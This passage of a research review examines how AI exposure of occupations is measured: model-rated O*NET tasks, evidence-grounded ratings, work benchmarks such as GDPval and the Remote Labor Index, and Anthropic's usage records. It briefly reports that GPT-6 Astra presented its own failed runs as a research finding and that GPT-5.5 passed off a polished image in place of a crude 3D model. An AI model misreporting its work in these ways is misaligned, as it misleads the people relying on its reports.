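Dominski and Lee came closest to isolating capability drift. They described five stages of AI to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked each one what percentage of each O\*NET task AI could perform at every stage. This gave two sets of scores for 513 occupations. The table shows the average scores, out of 100.

| Stage of AI | Start | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
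|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machine learning before ChatGPT | – | 24.6 | 30.6 |
| 2. Early language models | December 2022 | 33.5 | 41.9 |
| 3. Models that also handle images | October 2023 | 48.1 | 56.0 |
| 4. Reasoning models | December 2024 | 63.7 | 70.7 |
| 5. Autonomous agents | No date | 81.1 | 84.1 |

Claude's averages were 3 to 8 points higher at every stage. That gap is smaller than almost every increase from one stage to the next, so in this study the scores depended more on which AI was imagined than on which model did the rating. The increases also varied by occupation. From the first stage to the third, GPT-4o's scores rose by 42 points for writers and authors and by 8 for locksmiths. If these ratings are even roughly right, no single correction applied to every occupation could bring old scores up to date.

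The results are two models' predictions about AI, though, not measurements of what AI could do. A model given five descriptions of increasingly capable systems will almost certainly produce increasing percentages. Both models came out in mid-2024, before the reasoning models that define the fourth stage, so their ratings for that stage were based only on a description. Dominski and Lee call the fifth stage forward-looking because autonomous agents were not widely available when they wrote.

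Some of the numbers are hard to believe. At the fifth stage, GPT-4o gave the least exposed of the 513 occupations a score of 43, although Eloundou and colleagues had found 34 occupations with no exposed tasks. Some occupations' scores also fell between the first stage and the second, by up to 6 points in GPT-4o's ratings and 11 in Claude's. The models may have rated specialised machine learning above an early chatbot for certain jobs, but a drop is still strange if each stage keeps the abilities of the one before.

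Dominski and Lee argue that the strong agreement between their two raters reduces worries about the bias of any one model. The agreement does make a quirk of GPT-4o or Claude a less likely explanation, but both models could still be wrong in the same way.

### Supplying evidence to the raters

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi want researchers to "ground" the ratings by supplying outside evidence and requiring the model to use it. In their first paper, from May 2026, they used three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They gave the models news reports and research abstracts relevant to each task, along with survey data about the occupation's working conditions.

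They first tested how stable the ratings were without this material by raising the model's temperature from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. More than 20% of the labels changed, although the model, task and rubric stayed the same. With the evidence and the more detailed instructions that came with it, fewer than 1.6% changed.

That is a large improvement in consistency, but consistent ratings can still be wrong. If the retrieved articles exaggerate what AI can do in law firms, a grounded model may repeat the exaggeration every time. Mouchel and colleagues therefore also tested which labels people preferred, by showing five annotators both labels for 200 cases where the grounded and ungrounded ones differed. The majority chose the grounded label in 70.1% of cases, the ungrounded one in 24.3%, and neither in 5.6%.

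This is weak support. All five annotators were authors or members of the research group, and although they could not see which label was which, they probably knew what result the group hoped for. They also agreed with one another only moderately, at 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance. Two language models used as judges also favoured the grounded labels, but they read the explanations given with the labels, and an explanation that cites evidence may look better even if its label is wrong.

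The second paper, *Who Counts as Exposed?*, came out in November 2026 and has a stronger design. Seven open-weight models from six developers each rated all 18,796 O\*NET tasks twice, under a rubric that assumes a 2026 agent. In one run, the model received up to five passages from a collection of about 53,000 news articles and abstracts, along with six survey measures of working conditions. It also had to split the task into two to five parts and base its label on the part that takes up most of the worker's time. In the other run, it received only the task, the occupation and the rubric.

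| Scores | Rubric | Raters | Evidence supplied | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | 2023 | GPT-4 | No | 0.348 |
| *Who Counts as Exposed?*, ungrounded | 2026 | Seven open models | No | 0.465 |
| *Who Counts as Exposed?*, grounded | 2026 | Seven open models | Yes | 0.311 |

Compared with 2023, exposure rose by a third in the ungrounded scores and fell by about a tenth in the grounded ones. Neither change measures AI progress. The researchers warn that the rubric, the models and the prompt all differ in every comparison with the 2023 scores. Only the drop from 0.465 to 0.311 has a narrower cause, since the rubric and the raters stayed the same. But the passages, the survey data and the instruction to break up the task were added together, so it is impossible to tell which of them lowered the scores.

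That package of evidence changed the average more than three years of AI progress, a new rubric and new raters did combined. It also reduced the headline count of American workers in occupations above 0.5 from 69.0 million to 39.0 million, with every model weighted equally.

A separate classification of O\*NET tasks as physical or non-physical allows a partial check of whether the lower figure is more accurate, because a good rater of 2026 software should generally score non-physical tasks higher. When one task of each kind is picked at random, the non-physical task scores higher 91.5% of the time in the ungrounded scores, 88.5% in the grounded scores and 81.5% in the 2023 scores (counting ties as half). Both new sets therefore order the tasks better than the old one, but grounding the scores in evidence made the order slightly worse. With evidence, 83.5% of physical tasks scored 0.10 or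 below, compared with 68.5% without it. On this test, grounding mainly lowered the scores, and nobody has an independent measure of how high they should be.

The estimate of 0.311 may be too low. The seven models are small, and the researchers say this may lead them to underrate what much larger systems can do. The news sources also cover office work far better than manual work, so a low score for a low-paid job may mean only that journalists haven't written about AI doing it. Even with grounding, the models' average ratings ranged from 0.205 to 0.369 on the sample where the researchers compared them.

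The researchers are more careful about preference tests in the November paper than they were in May. They ran new pairwise comparisons while developing the index, this time with three outside annotators and one author, but they don't treat the results as evidence because they selected the items instead of sampling them at random. They also say the labels have had no outside human validation, and they propose a test with randomly chosen tasks and annotators who have worked in the occupations.

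### How much credit for software that doesn't exist yet?

The grounded models' exposure ratings were lower than GPT-4's almost entirely because they gave fewer tasks the labels E2 and E3, which are for tasks that need added software or image capabilities. GPT-4 had given these labels to 41.4% of tasks, and the grounded models gave them to between 12% and 24%. Six of the seven grounded models gave the direct-exposure label, E1, to a larger share of tasks than GPT-4 did (13.5%).

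Better AI probably explains why some tasks moved up to E1, since a 2026 agent no longer needs special software for them. It doesn't explain why other tasks moved down to E0. That probably happened because the grounded models were less likely to assume that some future tool would halve the time they take.

The effect on the overall score depends on the integration weight given to E2 and E3 tasks. The researchers recalculated the number of American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 for five weights, using May 2021 employment figures throughout. For the last column, they adjusted each model's weight to match records of how people use Claude.

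| Credit for E2 and E3 | 2023 scores | Grounded | Grounded and adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 (the usual choice) | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

The same labels give different estimates of how exposure changed after 2023, depending on how much credit is given. The grounded scores imply that exposure more than doubled with no credit and fell by a third with full credit. At the usual half credit, the direction of the change depends on whether the researcher adjusts for Claude use.

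The arithmetic is simple. If $p_1$ is the share of tasks labelled E1, $p_2$ is the share labelled E2 or E3, and $\delta$ is the credit, the average score is

$$\bar{X} = p_1 + \delta\,p_2$$

GPT-4's average is therefore about $0.135 + 0.414\,\delta$. For the grounded models, suppose $p_2$ is 0.18, the middle of their range. Since their average at half credit is 0.311, $p_1$ must then be about 0.22, and their average is about $0.22 + 0.18\,\delta$. This average starts higher than GPT-4's but rises more slowly with $\delta$, so it is higher only when the credit $\delta$ is below roughly 0.37.

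The worker counts cross at a different credit value, between 0.5 and 0.75. At half credit, the grounded ratings give a lower average than the 2023 ratings but place more workers in occupations above the cut-off. Someone who reports only one of these figures can therefore truthfully say that exposure rose or that it fell, depending on which figure they choose.

Even the ranking of occupations depends on how much credit tasks rated E2 and E3 receive. The rank correlation between the 2023 scores and the grounded, adjusted scores is 0.92 when these tasks get half credit but only 0.54 when they get none. Much of the apparent agreement between the old and new rankings therefore depends on giving credit for software that raters had to imagine.

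The right credit for tasks that need extra software depends on the purpose of the index, so no data can settle it for a general index. A training agency that wants to know which workers an ordinary AI agent can help this year should use a credit near 0, while someone planning for the next decade might prefer 1. Henseke and colleagues addressed a narrower question by estimating which credit best matches British workers' reports of using AI. The estimate was below 0.5 for most of their nine raters, and the average was about 0.33 after they excluded one outlier, GLM 5.2. The estimates were imprecise, and six of the nine were statistically compatible with 0.5. The estimate for GLM 5.2 was 2.04, which would make tasks that need extra software count about twice as much as tasks a chatbot can already do.

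The new scores are at least less sensitive to the choice of how much credit to give. Going from no credit to full credit multiplies the 2023 count by more than 13, but the grounded count by only 3.5. Raters have less to imagine when the rubric assumes an agent with a browser and office software.

### Is it circular to let AI rate AI?

Yin and colleagues raise a more basic objection in the Northwestern University article, calling the approach "circular" because the technology under study is also used to measure its own reach. They argue that rerunning an old rubric with a new model systematically biases the new scores relative to the old ones. If newer models are more confident about what AI can do, measured exposure will rise with each release, even if the AI described in the rubric stays the same.

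Model ratings of AI exposure could be circular in two ways. First, a model may misjudge its own abilities. This is less of a concern for the seven open models in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, which rated a system more capable than themselves. Second, all the models were trained on similar text, which probably includes the academic and policy debate about AI exposure. A new model that appears to confirm the 2023 scores may partly be repeating what was written about them. Models from 2026 may also have been trained on accounts of how people already use AI, and may rate tasks by common practice even though the rubric is about technical possibility.

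Researchers usually deal with unreliable raters by averaging the scores of several. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) averages the scores of eight models so that the results don't depend on one model's tendency to score high or low. Six of the eight have open weights, so other researchers can repeat the ratings without relying on one company. Henseke and colleagues found that averaging the scores of their nine models raised reliability from 0.75 to 0.96.

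Averaging has a limit, which Henseke and colleagues set out in an equation. The rating that model $r$ gives to task $c$ is

$$G_c(r) = G_c^{*} + b_c + \delta_c(r) + u_c(r)$$

where $G_c^{*}$ is the true exposure, $b_c$ is an error that all models share, $\delta_c(r)$ is the model's systematic tendency (not the integration credit), and $u_c(r)$ is everything peculiar to that model and that task. Averaging over many models shrinks the last two terms, but $b_c$ is the same for every model and stays in full. The reliability of 0.96 therefore means that another panel of similar models would probably rank the work in nearly the same way. It doesn't mean that the ranking is 96% correct. If all nine models think that AI can do an accountant's reconciliations and it can't, the average will contain the same mistake.

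Grounding addresses the models' shared error better than adding more raters does, because it brings in outside information and lets critics read the passages and reasoning behind a label. It doesn't remove the error entirely, because the models still interpret the passages, and news reports about AI come from the same public discussion that the models learned from. The evidence so far supports using grounded ensembles to make ratings repeatable and open to checking, and to rank tasks, though the ungrounded ensemble ranked them about as well. The evidence does not yet support treating 0.311, or any other average, as the amount of work exposed to AI in 2026.

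Human raters can share mistaken beliefs too. People who do a job could try the tool on their own work, but human and AI raters usually rate a task after only reading a sentence about it.

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) simulates how a worker would use a language model for a task and bases the exposure label on the result. Under this method, 46.6% of 857 occupations had medium or high exposure in at least half of their tasks, compared with 68.7% when a model applied a rubric to the same occupations. The simulation lowered the estimate, as the news articles and survey data did. This agreement suggests that models rating from memory tend to overstate what AI can do at present. The size of the overstatement is unknown because neither method timed a real worker.

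## Can tests on real work track what AI can do?

Researchers can give an AI system a task and grade the result, instead of rating a description of the task. For example, they can have a model prepare a budget and ask an accountant whether it is good enough to use, rather than have a rater imagine how well the model would do. If the tasks and the graders' standards stay the same, repeating the test with each new model measures AI progress without the rater drift that makes repeated ratings hard to compare. But these tests are expensive and cover only some kinds of work. They also produce success rates, which researchers have to convert before comparing them with exposure labels.

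### Where the tasks come from and who grades them

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience modelled the tasks on their own work, and a task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts from the same occupation compare unlabelled work from the AI and a professional, and pick the better one or declare a tie. The task writers matched their tasks to O\*NET, and the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public cover 208 of 1,470 relevant O\*NET tasks.

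*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects that people had already completed, mostly for paying clients. Most came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, and they include product animations, architectural plans and data analyses. The average project took a professional 29 hours and cost $633. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version and whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's. The researchers sorted projects by Upwork's categories because O\*NET suited freelance work less well, so the results are hard to transfer to O\*NET occupations.

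del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, have a language model do nearly everything. It writes an exam for an O\*NET task, invents the materials (a set of accounts, for instance), and produces an answer key and a program that marks submissions. If the key itself doesn't get full marks from the program after several attempts, the exam is invalid. The researchers began with 2,058 core tasks in business, computing and management. They found only 149, or 7%, that a model could take an exam in using text alone, without a spreadsheet, web search or other tools.

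The test with the closest link to O\*NET is a large survey of workers. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had GPT-4 select O\*NET tasks where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 wrote short, realistic examples of these tasks, and 41 models answered them. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more means a manager would accept the answer without edits. By July 2026 the researchers had 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks, more than a third of those in O\*NET.

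METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Mertens and colleagues, METR's original study used 170 research and software tasks, such as finding a subtle bug. These tasks mostly have a definite right answer and are not linked to O\*NET.

### How the scores have changed

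Scores have risen quickly on every test that reports a success rate. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives GDPval's top score in February 2026, and *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) gives a Remote Labor Index result from summer 2026.

| Test | O\*NET tasks covered | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (wins and ties against a professional) | 208 in the public set | 47.6%, autumn 2025 | 74%, February 2026 |
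| Remote Labor Index (acceptable projects) | None | 2.5%, October 2025 | 15.8%, July 2026 |
| Generated exams (average mark) | 149 | 40.5%, models released in 2024 | 66%, models released in 2025 |
| Worker survey (acceptable answers on 1.5-hour tasks) | 6,648 | 60%, best models of mid-2024 | Over 70%, best models of mid-2025 |

Better models account for only part of these gains. The early agents on the Remote Labor Index had one hour per project and little useful software, according to Brand and Burnham. By summer 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised their drafts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored the 15.8%, also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other new models had $50. In the generated exams, the 2024 models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and other small or old systems, while the 2025 models included several of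 the strongest available. Part of the 26-point gain may therefore come from the choice of models.

The scores also rest on few cases. A score of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index is 6 projects out of 240, and 15.8% is 38. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reported in July that the first figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the evaluation.

None of the scores in the table describes the leading models of late 2026. Mertens and colleagues collected their first wave of ratings from September 2025 to July 2026, when the newest model in their survey was eleven months old. The Remote Labor Index score probably understates what newer models can do too, because many of its projects require an agent to operate graphical software, and newer models are better at this. In its September 2026 *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI reported that the model scored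 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's previous model scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes.

### From a success rate to an exposure label

Under the 2023 rubric, a task counts as exposed if AI halves the time it takes at equal quality. A success rate can show whether this is true if the researcher also knows how long it takes to check the AI's work. Suppose a task takes a person $T$ minutes, checking takes $r$ minutes, and the AI succeeds with probability $p$. If the worker checks every result and redoes the failures by hand, the average time is $r + (1-p)T$. This is no more than half of $T$ when

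$$p \geq 0.5 + \frac{r}{T}$$

To halve the time a worker spends on an hour-long task that takes 12 minutes to check, the AI must succeed at least 70% of the time. If checking takes more than half as long as the task, even a perfect AI cannot halve the time, because the worker still has to check everything. This could apply to an audit, where checking the conclusion may mean going through most of the documents again.

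Patwardhan and colleagues use a similar formula to estimate savings on GDPval's public tasks. On average, a task took an expert 404 minutes and a review took 109 minutes, so a model would have to succeed about 77% of the time for trying it first to halve the time needed. GPT-5 succeeded 39% of the time, which would save only about 11% of the time needed. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time, so trying it first would have made the work slower. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 74% in February 2026, which would save about 47%. With the same checking time, a further gain of three or four points in the success rate would change the average task from unexposed to exposed.

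The required success rate of 77% is probably too high, because the graders first had to read an unfamiliar request and its files. A worker who already knew the assignment might need only 30 minutes to check the result, which would lower the required rate to 57%.

The definition of success can matter even more. GDPval counts the AI's work as a failure whenever an expert prefers the professional's version. When other experts re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often judged the work "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If that holds for all of GPT-5's losses, about 18% of its work was unusable, leaving 82% usable. GPT-5 would pass the 77% threshold if usable work were enough, but fall far below it if the work had to match a professional's. The 2023 rubric requires equal quality, which supports the stricter count, though some of the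 "subpar" work might meet that requirement if the recipient would not notice or care about the difference.

The formula also assumes that failed work is worthless. If a worker can repair a failed result in half the time the task would take from scratch, the required success rate for the one-hour task falls from 70% to 40%. But a checker may miss mistakes, and one missed mistake can outweigh all the time saved. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic errors, which made up about 3% of GPT-5's failures.

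### Why steady gains flip labels suddenly

Exposure labels have only a few values, so they can stay the same for years while success rates rise. In the worker survey, the best models gained 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year. The table shows an imaginary office worker with five one-hour tasks, each needing 12 minutes of checking, as the AI gains 9 points a year on each.

| Year | AI success rate on each task | Average time saved | Tasks counted as exposed |
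|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40%, 54%, 56%, 58%, 60% | 34% | 0 of 5 |
| 1 | 49%, 63%, 65%, 67%, 69% | 43% | 0 of 5 |
| 2 | 58%, 72%, 74%, 76%, 78% | 52% | 4 of 5 |
| 3 | 67%, 81%, 83%, 85%, 87% | 61% | 4 of 5 |

The time saved rises by 9 points every year, but the exposure score goes from 0 to 0.8 in one year and then stays there. A researcher who re-rated this job after a year would conclude that the old estimate was still good, but after another year would think that AI had suddenly learned to do most of the job.

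Real tasks may bunch together like this. At the start of the period that Mertens and colleagues studied, the best models' predicted success rate ranged only from 67% for tasks of about six minutes to 44% for tasks of about five days. Because this range is narrow, a steady rise could carry many tasks past the threshold within a few years. Tasks are less bunched than these figures suggest, because the figures are averages for each task length and individual tasks vary more. Checking times also vary, so tasks have different thresholds.

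Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 AI will reach success rates of 88–97% on most of the tasks in their survey. They call this an upper bound because the growth in computing power behind past progress may slow. But their trend includes no model released after August 2025. The Epoch index has since risen by as many points as it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the projection may be too low.

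### Is longer work harder for AI?

METR and the worker survey give different answers. Both fit the same kind of curve,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \log_{10} T$$

where $p$ is the success rate, $T$ is the time the task takes a person, $\alpha$ sets the height of the curve and $\beta$ its slope. Mertens and colleagues estimate a slope of −0.27 from their own data and −1.08 from METR's. If a model succeeds 60% of the time on some task, the shallow slope predicts 53% on a task ten times as long, while the steep slope predicts 34%.

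They call the steep pattern a "crashing wave" and the shallow one a "rising tide". In a crashing wave, AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length, then does the same at the next length. In a rising tide, it improves slowly on tasks of every length. The researchers checked whether METR's very short tasks explained the difference, but removing them barely changed the slope. They think the kind of work is a more likely reason. In programming, one wrong step can ruin everything after it, while a long report with a weak paragraph may still be useful.

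The Remote Labor Index supports them on this point. Success on its projects does not fall as they get longer. Current models fail at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finish others in minutes that take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided not to report time horizons for these projects.

A shallow slope also makes the time horizon a poor measure of progress. The horizon is the task length at which success is 50%, or $10^{-\alpha/\beta}$. If a new model raises success at that length from 50% to 52.5%, the horizon grows by about 24% with METR's slope but more than doubles with the survey's. Between the March and July 2026 versions of the survey paper, the estimated doubling time for feasible task length fell from 3.8 months to 2.7, while the estimated yearly gain in success rate hardly changed. Mertens and colleagues prefer the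 success rate for this reason, and it is also the input required for the exposure formula.

### Which work is missing?

None of these tests covers physical work, and they leave out most work with other people. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on tacit knowledge or proprietary software. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to a client or whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Their projects lean heavily towards design, video and other visual work, because evaluators had to be able to inspect the results in a web browser.

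The worker survey has the widest coverage, but its success rates are easy to misread as measures of exposure. Installation, maintenance and repair has the highest rate of any job family, at 69.0%, and legal work has the lowest, at 49.8%. Yet a mechanic's job is not more exposed to a chatbot than a lawyer's. The survey includes only tasks that involve a substantial amount of text, which probably make up a small part of a mechanic's work. If, hypothetically, a quarter of the mechanic's tasks and nine-tenths of the lawyer's qualified, the success rates over the whole job would be about 17% and 45%.

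The survey also shares some weaknesses of exposure ratings. GPT-4 decided which O\*NET tasks were worth testing and excluded 37% of them. If a newer system can do some of the excluded tasks, the survey won't show it. GPT-5 then wrote the examples, each about 150 words long and containing everything needed for the answer. Workers could reject unrealistic examples, but a language model may still tend to describe work in a form that suits language models.

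Some testers think broad coverage is the wrong aim. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to choose test domains by their share of GDP or from O\*NET. They argue that the best models are already too expensive for many tasks, and their own test covers fields where those models could be most valuable, such as chip design and cybersecurity. This makes sense for comparing the strongest models, but it would not help update exposure scores for the whole workforce, since most people work in fields the test omits.

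### How reliable are the graders?

Experts often disagree about which of two pieces of work is better. On GDPval, two human graders agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Two people choosing at random between the AI's version and the professional's would agree 50% of the time. The overall score is much steadier than any single verdict because it averages over many tasks, but an exposure label for one task would depend on very few verdicts.

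The Remote Labor Index has a much higher agreement rate, above 94%, but graders could reach that rate by chance when the best agent completes only 2.5% of projects. Two graders who each accepted that share at random would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both reject almost everything. Agreement on rejecting bad work also doesn't show how graders will judge borderline work, which becomes more common as models improve. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page labels the test "Not enough info". The researchers keep 230 of the 240 projects private so that developers can't train models on them, which also makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

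AI graders are cheaper, but they can bring rater drift back. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. It then accepted far too much of the work of two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by humans | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

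This automated judge overestimated the success rates of both new models by more than a factor of two. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents still struggle with the software needed to do this. The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help show which model is better, but not how much work a model can do.

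The generated exams avoid part of this problem because a program compares each answer with a key, so a wrong tax calculation doesn't score higher for looking polished. But the same language model wrote both the question and the key, and del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler say that considerable validation work remains.

### From tidy tasks to whole projects

In February 2026 the best models scored 74% on GDPval, 4% on the Remote Labor Index, and 30% on APEX-Agents, which uses tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law. The same generation of AI therefore looked close to professional standard or almost useless, depending on the test.

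One possible explanation is that errors add up. If a project has ten parts, the AI gets each one right 74% of the time, and the client accepts the project only if every part is right, then about 5% of projects succeed. Raising the rate for each part to 95% would bring project success to about 60%. Success on parts of a job therefore shouldn't be treated as success on the whole. But this probably doesn't explain most of the gap here, because longer projects would then fail more often, and on the Remote Labor Index they don't. In February, before the Center for AI Safety published that result, Brand and Burnham attributed the low Remote Labor Index scores partly to the length of the projects. They also cited a general weakness at tasks that involve images, sound or video, and suspected that poorly suited software had held the models back.

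Missing context is another likely cause of failure in ordinary jobs. GDPval's tasks come with all the necessary files and precise instructions, but an employee often has to work out what the manager wants and where the data are. Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by cutting the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval's success rates are therefore probably higher than AI would achieve in a real office.

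Epoch AI tried to include more of that context by testing six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics, according to *The Epoch Brief*. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work, so treating that figure as a success rate in the exposure formula would give a badly wrong answer. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so that 22% of runs produced no answer, and then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying. The newer models in Hong's November test also fell short. Eleven tasks from one research organisation can't represent office work in general, but this is the most recent evidence, and it comes from people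 who know what the work requires.

### Tests go out of date too

A test stops measuring progress once models can do nearly all of its tasks. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham considered GDPval the closest of the three tests to that point. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human work that models are compared against with work by increasingly strong models, so that new systems always have something to beat. The test could still rank models, but its scores would no longer show how AI compares with a professional, and exposure estimates depend on that comparison.

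The tasks also go out of date. About 5% of GDPval's tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One requires a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is much easier for a model that can look up what happened. A rising score may therefore partly reflect tasks getting easier. Two public tasks already depended on web pages that no longer worked.

Removing easy tasks causes the opposite error. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from Epoch's test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Under the 2023 rubric, the label for such a task should change to exposed. With such tasks removed, the average covers only work that AI still does badly, so the score can stay flat while AI takes over more tasks.

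## Can records of AI use keep an estimate current?

Testing AI on real work is slow and expensive, but people use AI systems for real work every day, and the companies that run those systems keep records. If thousands of people use Claude to reconcile accounts, researchers don't have to guess whether AI can help with that task. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have used such records to score occupations, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics draws on two of these sources for its exposure categories.

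Scores based on records of AI use can be updated as new records arrive, but Anthropic and OpenAI still use labels from 2023 to decide which tasks can count. The records also depend on who uses a product, so they can change even when the technology does not.

### From conversations to occupations

A classifier matches each conversation to a task or work activity in O\*NET. Anthropic's classifier picks the task description closest in meaning to the conversation, according to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026). Researchers then count the conversations for each task and combine the counts into scores for the occupations that include those tasks.

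Bick, Blandin and colleagues explain in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) that the companies define a conversation differently. OpenAI counts every message a user sends, while Anthropic counts a whole exchange once. Microsoft also starts from the whole exchange but can divide it among several activities. The choice of definition can greatly affect measured use. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median exchange that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in the company's chat and Cowork products, but only one human prompt in Claude Code, its programming agent. If a writer moved from one to the other, a count of messages would fall steeply even though AI was doing at least as much of the work.

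The classifiers usually have no information about the user's job, so the score for accountants comes from conversations that resemble accounting tasks, including a florist's request for help with the shop's tax return.

### Anthropic's observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, built Anthropic's measure, which they call observed exposure, in four steps:

1. They admit a task only if Eloundou and colleagues' labels rate it as feasible for a language model, either alone or with added software.
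2. They count the task as covered if Claude's records from August and November 2025 contain enough work-related use of it. Where several tasks have very similar descriptions, they split the count between them.
3. They give full weight to fully automated use and half weight to use in which AI assists a person.
4. They average the results for each occupation, weighting each task by the share of working time it takes.

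In simplified form, the score is

$$O = \sum_i w_i\, f_i\, u_i\, m_i$$

where $w_i$ is the task's share of working time, $f_i$ is 1 if the 2023 labels call it feasible and 0 if not, $u_i$ is 1 if its use passes the threshold and 0 if not, and $m_i$ is the weight for automation. The table applies this to an imaginary stock clerk.

| Task | Share of week | 2023 label | Recorded use | Adds to score |
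|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to customers | 30% | E1 | Fully automated | 0.30 |
| Drafting reports | 30% | E1 | Assists the clerk | 0.15 |
| Translating product sheets | 20% | E1 | Below the threshold | 0 |
| Reviewing video of deliveries for damage | 20% | E0 | Fully automated | 0 |

The clerk scores 0.45. Without the 2023 filter, the video task would count too, and the score would be 0.65.

The usage threshold is a judgment call, as Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge, and so are the weight for automation and the treatment of tasks too rare to appear in the sample. They report that occupations keep nearly the same order under many alternative choices. This supports the rankings but is little evidence for the scores themselves, which a stricter threshold would lower. About 30% of American workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, because their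 tasks appeared too rarely in the records.

Because the score gives automation more weight, it can also rise without any new capability. If the stock clerk stops revising reports with Claude line by line and hands the whole task to an agent, that task's contribution doubles from 0.15 to 0.30. Anthropic's comparison of blog posts suggests that people delegate more when they switch products. Even among conversations that used the same model, Sonnet, those in Claude Code gave the AI more autonomy.

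In computing and mathematical occupations, observed exposure was 33%, while theoretical exposure based on the 2023 labels was 94%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers were at 67%. Massenkoff and McCrory expect use to grow until it matches theoretical exposure. They describe theoretical exposure as what language models could do, but it measures what raters in early 2023 thought language models and software built on them could do.

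### Tasks that the filter hides

Massenkoff and McCrory report that 97% of observed tasks fall into categories labelled feasible in 2023. The chart behind this figure measures Claude usage, of which 68% went to tasks labelled feasible for a language model alone and 3% to tasks labelled infeasible. Since a few popular tasks can account for much of the usage, tasks labelled infeasible could make up more than 3% of the observed tasks.

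The close match is good evidence that the 2023 raters identified the kinds of work people would bring to a chatbot, but much weaker evidence that the labels are still current. The feasible group included every task for which raters could easily imagine useful software, which was already more than half of all tasks. The records also come from a product used mostly through text, so users had few chances to try work that depends on video or machinery.

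Some of the remaining 3% may be mistakes. For example, if a gardener asks how to prune an apple tree, the conversation may be matched to the task of pruning trees, although Claude only gave advice. The filter is reasonable because it removes such errors, but it also removes every task that AI has become able to do since 2023, however often people use AI for it. Updating the usage records would not help, because $f_i$ stays at zero for those tasks until someone rates them again under a current capability baseline.

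Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that the 2023 labels could be updated. Anthropic surveyed Claude users in spring 2026 and again compared their answers with observed exposure and the theoretical measure. In September, Anthropic estimated from its study of robots that robots or language models could do about 80% of American job tasks, measured by working time. That estimate did not come from a new filter for observed exposure. Anthropic last updated the public page for its usage index on 26 June 2026, before the record-setting models of that autumn.

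With the June report, Anthropic also began sampling conversations every day instead of using seven-day samples. It did this partly because chat transcripts no longer captured how people use AI, as more of them give Claude long tasks to carry out by itself. The change probably makes the records more accurate, but it makes them harder to compare with earlier ones. If coverage rises in the next release, some of the increase may come from better sampling.

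### OpenAI's framework

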